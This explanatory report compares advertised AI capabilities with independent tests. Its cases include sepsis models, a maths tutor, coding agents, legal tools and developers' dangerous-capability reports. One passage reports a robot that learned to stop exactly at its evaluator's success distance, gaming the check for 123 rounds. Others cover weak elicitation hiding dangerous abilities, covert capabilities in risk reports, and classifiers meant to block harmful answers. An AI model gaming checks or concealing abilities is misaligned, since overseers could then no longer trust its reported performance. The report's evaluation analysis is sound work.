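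## Which advertised features of other AI products have survived outside testing?

Software that helps radiologists read mammograms and a Google DeepMind model that forecasts hurricanes have done well compared with existing practice. An updated hospital model for predicting sepsis roughly matched its maker's figures. A much-publicised "brain-inspired" design, an AI-text detector and several legal research tools have done worse. For an AI maths tutor, the largest trial so far can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice exercises around it. These are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how often such claims fail.

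### A brain-inspired design that added little

In June 2025 Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with 27 million weights. One module plans slowly and another works out details quickly, which its designers say resembles processing in the brain. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Guan Wang and colleagues (2025) described it as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation" and reported a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

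ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, repeated the test and then examined the model's components. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32 percent of 100 puzzles that are not available online, 9 points below the original figure. This is weak evidence that the original figure was inflated, because the hidden puzzles may be harder and, with only 100 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points.

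For the ablation, the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind language models) of the same size and trained it the same way. They also varied the other parts of the system.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
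| Up to eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| No training puzzles from outside the evaluation set | 31% instead of 41% |

"Refinement" means that the model feeds its answer back into itself to improve it. Wang and colleagues had described this loop in their paper, but most of the excitement was about the two modules. ARC Prize concluded that the modules had minimal impact. That slightly overstates the result, because the 5-point difference is an eighth of HRM's score and well outside the 2-point margin used earlier for compressed models. But the testers hadn't tuned the transformer, which also used less computation, so the modules' contribution may be smaller than 5 points. Without refinement, HRM and the transformer scored about the same.

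The refinement loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than one trained with a single pass, so testers who only switched refinement off in the finished model would have badly underestimated the loop's contribution. As a rule, if a part can be switched off harmlessly, the product can be built without it, but this loop is an exception.

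HRM also can't attempt a puzzle that it wasn't trained on, which matters for the claim of general-purpose reasoning. This is because it answers using an ID number that it learned to associate with the puzzle during training, rather than the puzzle's worked examples. The designers told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the model the examples and that ID numbers worked much better with so little data, but ARC Prize did not check this.

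A successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, kept the refinement and scored 45 percent with only 7 million weights, as ARC Prize later reported. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the model's score fell to zero when testers gave it a blank or random ID. Voting over 1,000 samples instead of answering once added 10.75 points to its score.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents are programs that use a language model to edit software on their own. Their makers recommend adding a file, often called AGENTS.md, with a description of the project and instructions for working on it. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and many agents can write it themselves.

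*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without context files such as AGENTS.md. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. With agent-generated files, the average success rate fell by 0.5 percent on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 percent on the new ones. Neither change was statistically significant, but the average cost per task rose by 20 and 23 percent. With the developers' own files, the success rate rose by 2.4 percent, which was not significant either (p = 0.21).

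The paper concludes that the files don't generally improve success rates. That is a reasonable conclusion for generated files, since users would pay about a fifth more for a success rate that was, if anything, slightly lower. The result for developers' files is less clear. If the 2.4 percent is in percentage points, the p-value implies a standard error of about 2 points and a 90 percent interval from roughly −1 to +6. The test therefore can't rule out a gain of 5 points, which some teams would gladly pay for.

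The agents followed the instructions in the context files, and they ran more tests and explored more of the code as a result. One possible reason the instructions didn't help more is that a project's ordinary documentation often contains the same information. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that aren't already documented, such as unusual conventions. They measured success by whether the code passed its tests, which would miss some of the benefit of an instruction about style. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which the files made one family of agents more efficient, but notes that that study didn't control for how the agents received the files.

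### A maths tutor that students seldom consulted

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo asks students guiding questions instead of giving them answers. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, predicted a revolution in learning.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, reported in *One Click Away*. Within each school, they randomly chose the grades in which students behind in maths would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included other maths software. The program raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. A gain of 0.08 would move an average student from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

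The trial's result is the effect of the whole program. To measure Khanmigo's contribution, the researchers would have needed a third group that used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off. They compared their result, a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice, with an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI. That study had found an average gain of 0.0047, and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms, so the exercises alone could plausibly explain the trial's result.

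These results are consistent with a tutor that adds a third to the benefit of each hour, but also with one that adds nothing. The trial's estimate is higher than the earlier average, even though its students were of a kind that usually gains less per hour, but its 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to about 0.015.

Khanmigo is unlikely to have made a large contribution, judging by records of how students used it. Almost all of them tried it, but even in sessions where an answer was wrong, the median student wrote to it just 17 percent of the time. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5 percent of all messages. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

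Low use is part of the result for a school deciding whether to buy the product, because its own students would probably use it about as little. But the trial provides little evidence about whether AI tutoring works for students who talk to the tutor regularly. In a companion experiment with one class, Oreopoulos, Low and a colleague randomised access to an AI tutor directly. The tutor improved students' accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

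In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan welcomed the study and acknowledged the low use of Khanmigo. He preferred a different figure from the study, 0.14 standard deviations, and mistakenly said the researchers had calculated it by isolating students who stayed in the remedial program for the whole second year. They instead divided the second-year effect on everyone, 0.084, by the share of time that students assigned to the program spent in it, about 0.6. This assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave the program. If they keep benefiting, 0.14 is too high. The 0.14 figure also describes the whole program rather than the tutor.

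Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been "a non-event" for many students, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take part in practice without waiting for students to ask. An earlier, smaller change in January 2026 made the tutor open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

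### Epic's sepsis model, before and after

Sepsis is a severe and often fatal response to infection. Epic Systems, whose records software is in more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

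Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

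According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and had not done the tuning that hospitals need to do first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. This is a real benefit, but those patients were one in every 38 the model flagged.

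The definition of sepsis explains more of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers says that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on such a test by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after treatment began. The researcher added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, so both figures may be correct but measure different things. Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

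In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Company staff told researchers that it had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems.

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases |
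|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% |

Epic's claim held up. The researchers also ran the first version on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version performed better at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

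These AUCs make the model sound more useful than it is, because many of the patients were easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing doctors the scores. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. People who went home from the emergency department accounted for 68 percent of the visits, and hardly any of them had sepsis.

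The four-site test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic says the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

### Legal research tools that promised no invented citations

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, and lawyers have got into trouble for citing court cases that chatbots invented. Companies that sell legal research tools said they had largely solved this problem by having the program look up real documents before it answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

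*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model tested for comparison, so looking up documents did help. In one answer, a Thomson Reuters tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The products have changed since 2024, and the models behind them have improved a great deal, so these rates are a poor guide to what lawyers can buy now.

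LexisNexis's claim was narrower than it sounds, because a linked citation can lead to a real case even if the answer misstates what the court decided. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it, which is closer to what a lawyer would care about. The published version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) notes that companies often didn't define the term.

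Damien Charlotin later compared the companies' old and new marketing pages. A summary by beSpacific, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), reports that the main companies had been somewhat more cautious than the others, but most had still overclaimed and then backed down, at least implicitly. Charlotin's own article, published by LLRX under the same title, quotes a lawyer who had to explain a filing with hallucinations in it. The lawyer said the maker of a program called EVE had given assurances about "safeguards in place to minimize hallucinations". The lawyer had an obvious reason to blame the company. Softer claims like this one are also much harder to test than a claim of 100 percent, because a tool could have safeguards and still invent a case in every tenth answer.

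### What the FTC required of Workado

Workado claimed that its text detector was 98 percent accurate, which was precise enough for a test to refute. The FTC disputed the company's claim that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

The FTC's order became final on 28 August 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). It bars Workado from making unsupported claims and requires it to keep the evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. Within a day of making such a claim, Workado must describe that evidence on the product's web pages. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's analysis, the order covers detectors of AI-generated images and video and lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

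The duty to publish evidence helps outsiders see what to try to replicate. But it applies only to Workado, and the FTC's analysis doesn't mention any requirement that the evidence come from outside the company. Consumer-protection law of this kind also works slowly, deals with one seller at a time, and usually depends on someone having already tested the product.

### Breast screening and hurricanes

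In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard practice or screening by radiologists with AI support. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI also cut the number of readings radiologists did by 44 percent.

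The percentages count a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed between screenings. Such cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the standard group had 100 cancers, about 74 found at screening and 26 later, the reported figures imply that an AI group with the same number of women screened would have had about 95 found at screening and 23 later. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 21 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 3 fewer found later.

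Since the women were assigned to groups at random, each group should have contained about the same number of women with cancer. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have caused symptoms eventually, and the women who had them may benefit from earlier treatment. Other cancers might never have caused harm. The trial supports the claim that AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, but it doesn't yet show that fewer women die.

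Hurricane forecasts are easier to judge because the storm's actual path is known afterwards. Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model's predictions for the 2026 season up to 6 September with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The model was better at predicting storms' paths, by up to 30 percent at five days, and about as good at predicting their strength.

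The comparison was demanding because the official forecasters could consult DeepMind's model along with their other tools. But the 30 percent figure is the model's largest advantage, and it comes from part of one season. Forecasts for the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so a few unusual storms could change the result considerably.

The mammography and hurricane tests compared the AI with what people were already using, and the seller did not decide what counted as a correct answer. A hospital or a forecaster can act on a good result from such a test. The trial of Khanmigo had the same strengths but found only a modest gain. The mammography and hurricane claims were also about how well a whole system does one narrow job. HRM's two modules, Khanmigo and HireVue's facial analysis were parts of larger systems, and a system can work well even if the part that attracts the most attention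 adds very little.

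## How often do advertised AI capabilities fail such tests?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often advertised AI capabilities turn out to be negligible. The closest surveys count products without published evidence, or systems that did worse on a new test than on their first, but a product in either group may still do much of what its seller claims. Published failures are also a poor guide, because people are more likely to test products they already doubt.

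### What a failure rate needs

To calculate a failure rate, researchers first need to choose products without knowing how each would perform. They could use every product in a public register on a certain date, but not the products that journalists criticised last year.

They also need to pick one claim per product, by a fixed rule. Suppose that each product makes four claims and that each claim has an independent 10 percent chance of being false. The share of products with at least one false claim is then

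1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

so researchers who failed a product for any false claim would report more than three times the rate for single claims. HireVue would fail on its facial analysis, for example, even though its interview scores seem to have some predictive value.

Researchers have to set the rule for failure, including the margin below which an ability counts as negligible, before they see the results. They then have to test every product on the list, or a random sample of them, and publish all the results.

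### Products with no published results

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies that sell AI to public agencies to fill in a 23-question fact sheet. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 fact sheets that companies had submitted by October 2025. The coalition asks how well each product performs, but 21 of the 39 sheets gave no results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Some of the sheets with results gave a figure that nobody outside the company could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used public data.

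A company with a strong, independently confirmed result would presumably want to mention it, so silence is evidence against a product. It is weak evidence, because the companies knew that competitors could read many of the completed forms, and they worried about legal risk. Several treated the form mainly as an advertisement. The coalition mostly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy.

Medical software shows why it would be misleading to count a lack of published studies as failure. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products on sale to European radiology departments in 2020 and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for 173 products on sale in March 2023 and found at least one study for 66 percent.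 Among the 85 products that appeared in both reviews, the share with no study fell from 61 to 19 percent, or from about 52 products to 16. A researcher who had counted those 52 as failures in 2020 would have had to reconsider more than two-thirds of them three years later.

Some products without studies may have had unpublished evidence, since European regulators can require clinical data that the public never sees. Both reviews also counted studies regardless of their results, so a product with studies did not necessarily perform well. Sellers helped fund or write about half of the studies in the first review and slightly more than half of the newer ones. Only 31 percent of the products in 2023 had a study of anything beyond feasibility and accuracy, such as whether the software changed doctors' decisions or patients' health.

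### Systems that do worse on a second test

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected studies that had tested an algorithm both on data like those its developers used and on data from elsewhere. Of 86 algorithms, 81 percent did at least slightly worse on the outside data. On accuracy measures, most of which run from 0 to 1 in this field, 49 percent lost 0.05 or more and 24 percent lost 0.10 or more. The failure rate therefore depends on how large a drop counts as a failure.

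The 81 percent figure is less bad than it sounds, because chance would lower the scores of about half the algorithms even if outside data made no difference. Chance is less likely to explain the larger losses. If an algorithm had a true AUC of 0.90 everywhere, and each of its two tests used 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, its score would fall by 0.05 or more about 14 percent of the time and by 0.10 or more about 1 percent of the time. The review found losses of these sizes far more often.

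An algorithm that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 can still help a radiologist, though the same 0.10 loss would reduce one that started at 0.60 to guessing. Many of the 86 algorithms were research projects, not products. The outside datasets tended to be small, and Yu and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite a finding that only 6 percent of recent papers on medical deep learning included a test on outside data.

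*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) surveys 90 studies of AI systems whose researchers described them as self-improving. Such a system proposes changes to its own prompts, tools or weights, keeps the ones that raise its score on practice tasks, and repeats the process. In 22 of the studies (24 percent), the researchers reported gains on the practice tasks that a separate test did not fully confirm.

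However, 64 of the 90 studies didn't report the two kinds of score together, so the scores couldn't be compared. Of the other 26, 22 (85 percent) had a gap. Chen and colleagues warn that their cases are "not a failure rate", and the warning applies to both percentages. Some of the gaps concern a rival method or a discarded version of the system. An AI assistant also did most of the coding, and it matched the final answer 81 percent of the time in a sample that people checked.

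The cases differ greatly in how much of the gain survived. One robot kept passing its tests for 123 rounds without ever completing the task it was supposed to learn. Its evaluator counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a certain distance of the target, and the robot had learned to stop exactly at that distance. A coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine did improve, but by less than its practice scores suggested. It rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on its practice tasks and gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not practised on.

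Scores can fall on a second test even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that if chance affects each score independently, the developer will keep about four changes and the score will rise by 2.5 times its standard error. On a 500-question test with scores near 80 percent, luck alone would add about 4.5 points. The gain would be smaller if every version answered the same questions, because their errors would be similar. In one study that the survey covers, researchers retested 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. When a seller advertises the best of many results, outsiders will probably get a lower score.

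| Survey | What the researchers counted | Result | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Fact sheets with no performance results | 21 of 39 | No evidence published |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | Radiology products with no peer-reviewed study, 2020 | 64 of 100 | No evidence published |
| Antonissen and colleagues | The same, 2023 | 34% of 173 | No evidence published |
| Yu and colleagues | Algorithms that lost 0.10 or more on outside data | 21 of 86 | Smaller than first reported |
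| Chen and colleagues | Studies with gains that a separate test did not fully confirm | 22 of 90 | Usually smaller than first reported |

None of these surveys counts how many advertised abilities are negligible. That would require a margin for each claim, which sellers rarely provide. Singh found no margin in any of 16 claims that compressed language models match their originals.

### Why published failures mislead

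Imagine a market of 1,000 AI products, of which 200 are hollow, meaning that the advertised ability is negligible. The other 800 are sound. Hollow products attract complaints and curious journalists, so outsiders publish tests of 10 percent of them but only 1 percent of the sound ones. If all the tests are correct, the published record contains

200 × 10% = 20 failures

800 × 1% = 8 successes

and 20 of the 28 results, or 71 percent, are failures. The true rate is 20 percent. Collecting more results wouldn't help, because a market a hundred times larger would produce 2,800 results and the same 71 percent.

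Selection can also make products look better than they are. If sellers pay for most tests and withhold the bad results, the published record might cover 1 percent of hollow products and 10 percent of sound ones. In the same market, that would mean 2 failures and 80 successes, a failure rate of 2.4 percent.

Both examples follow from one formula, in which the odds are the number of failures for each success:

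published odds = true odds × (chance that a hollow product gets a published test / chance that a sound one does)

In the first example, the true odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the ratio of chances is 10. The published odds are therefore 2.5, which is equivalent to 71 percent. Anyone who knew the ratio could calculate the true rate from the published record, but nobody knows it for real AI products. The ratio probably varies a lot between markets. The FTC pursues companies it suspects of deception, as it did with Workado, whereas sellers were involved in about half of the radiology studies.

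### When the outside test is wrong

Outside testers also make mistakes. Suppose they test all 1,000 products in the imaginary market and catch every hollow one, but wrongly fail 10 percent of the sound ones. They would report 280 failures instead of 200, and two in seven of those products should have passed.

A sound product can fail a test because the testers used an old version. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. Using Epoch AI's index of general capability, they compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

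The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when testing took place, so the researchers had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Those papers may also have been done with unusual care in other ways.

Testers can also use a current model badly. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, and a tester who leaves it off may see the model fail at something it can do. Of the papers on such models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21 percent stated whether reasoning was on. Small losses can compound. If a tester makes nine choices that each reduce the model's performance by 10 percent, and the effects are independent, the model performs at 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, of its full level.

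Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. An old test may also have been a fair check of what the company was advertising then. The University of Michigan's finding that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly remains valid, although a hospital can learn little from it about the second. About half of the abstracts, however, draw conclusions about "AI" in general, which encourages readers to apply old results to new products.

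### Did AI slow programmers down?

The best-known negative result for AI coding tools comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

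The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a product saves time, even when the customers are experts who have just spent many hours using it.

The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial knew the code very well and worked on large projects with strict standards, so an assistant had less to offer them than it might offer a newcomer. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that coding tools were useless. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from a trial at Google a year earlier. The trial gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, and those with AI took about 21 percent less time, though the confidence interval was wide. Google had an interest in the result, but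 both trials may be right about their own settings. If a survey relied on only one of them, the choice of trial would determine whether the claim "AI makes programmers faster" counted as a failure or a success.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning programmers (with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time per task in either group.

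*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust these numbers. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The true savings were likely larger than the estimates, but the data can't show by how much. Selection can distort a single randomised trial as well as the published record.

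A later pilot avoided this problem by giving everybody AI and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program that trains a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and because it had no group without AI, it can't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

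Faster coding may also be the wrong thing to measure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the gains only partly reached the companies' software output. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. A seller's promise of faster coding could therefore be true and still disappoint a customer who hoped to release more software.

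### What range the evidence supports

Too many results are missing from the survey of self-improving systems to estimate closely how often gains fail a separate test. Of the 90 studies, 22 had a gap between the practice score and the separate test, four did not, and 64 are unknown. The share with a gap could therefore be anywhere from 24 percent, if none of the 64 would have shown one, to 96 percent, if all of them would have. A gap means only that the separate test didn't fully confirm the gain, so the share of studies with negligible gains can be no higher than the share with a gap.

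Some advertised AI capabilities have failed badly when tested and others have held up, so the share that are negligible is above zero and below 100 percent. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range. It does suggest that advertised capabilities are more often exaggerated than negligible, since most of the systems that did worse on a second test seem to have kept some of their ability, but that impression comes from cases that weren't randomly selected.

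A fairly small study could do much better. If researchers drew 100 products at random from a register, tested one claim for each and found that 20 failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 13 to 29 percent. The main difficulty would be getting access, especially for ablations, because sellers could refuse to take part. If 30 of the 100 refused and 14 of the other 70 failed, the true failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 14 to 44 percent.

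## What do developers' dangerous-capability reports claim, and does their evidence support it?

Leading AI developers publish a system card when they release a model, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover several models. In these documents, developers usually argue that a model lacks some dangerous ability or that safeguards keep the danger low. Outside reviewers have found that the published evidence often doesn't establish the conclusion, even when they think the conclusion is right. One conclusion, about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, may itself have been wrong.

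### How a developer gets from a threat to a verdict

A developer's argument about whether its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon normally has six steps, and readers have to take something on trust at each one.

| Step | Example | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice uses the model to make a known biological weapon | The developer has thought of the important routes to harm |
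| Capability threshold | The model would give the novice meaningful help | The line is in the right place |
| Stand-in tasks | Questions about solving laboratory problems | A model that fails them can't help with a weapon |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and repeated attempts | The testers got the best out of the model |
| Score | 60 percent correct | The developer reported all the relevant results |
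| Judgement | "Below the threshold" | A higher score would have changed the verdict |

Outsiders can run similar tests once a model is on sale. But a released model refuses many dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. Developers can test versions that don't refuse, and outsiders need their permission to test unreleased models.

Developers also set the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The report divides the argument about each threat into numbered claims. For the threat of a model acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, the first of eight claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section lists the possibility that they do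 as a limitation. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment.

### Scores without a pass mark

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected mainly that developers reported strong results and called the models safe without explaining why. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to be informative. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew that o3 was still short of that point, or what result would have changed its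 mind.

Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was weaker than Opus. Being weaker than Opus doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities in Sonnet.

The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not do well enough to be worrying on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research tool had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be worrying. Google DeepMind didn't give a threshold either, but Stein-Perlman accepted that its hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous.

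A model can score high without being dangerous, since the test may be much easier than the real task. But without a pass mark, readers can't tell whether any result would have counted against the model. The claims about compressed language models that Singh audited also lacked a pass mark.

### Tests that draw out too little

Stein-Perlman also complained that the companies' testers didn't get the best performance out of the models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, which exceeds Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times the difference Anthropic reported between the two models.

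The number of attempts also matters. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. To see how this can happen, take a model with a 10 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

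Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds that often can probably be improved to succeed much more often. Allowing several attempts is fair if the user can easily recognise the successful one, but it overstates the model's ability if each attempt takes a week of computing or if a failed break-in alerts the victim.

Meta's hacking tests were the worst example. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests gave it no good reason to conclude this. Weak tests do no harm when the model lacks the dangerous ability, but if Meta uses the same method on a later model, it could get a low score from a dangerous one, just as it got 5 percent from a model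 that could score 100.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how common they are.

Some of the developers' answers were already in their reports. Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, though Stein-Perlman objects that it should have explained the difference. Anthropic also argued that a model that fails certain hacking exercises is unlikely to help an expert attacker, because real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts. This is a good argument when a model fails, but it doesn't help interpret the results of a model that mostly passes.

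A very high pass mark can also be justified. Test tasks are short and self-contained, so a model might beat experts on them and still be little use in a project that lasts months. Developers who rely on this argument need to say how far above the experts a model would have to score before they would worry.

### When developers stopped ruling the danger out

Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might be able to give extremists, though not states, substantial help with biological weapons. They hadn't shown that the models could do this, but they no longer claimed to have ruled it out. Their case for safety now depended on classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous answers, and on security to stop thieves from copying a model and running it without the classifiers.

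Weak elicitation matters much less when a developer assumes the worst about its model, because its argument doesn't depend on a low score. Readers instead have to trust that the safeguards work and are always on. Anthropic and OpenAI published some evidence that their classifiers were hard to get around, but Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its own.

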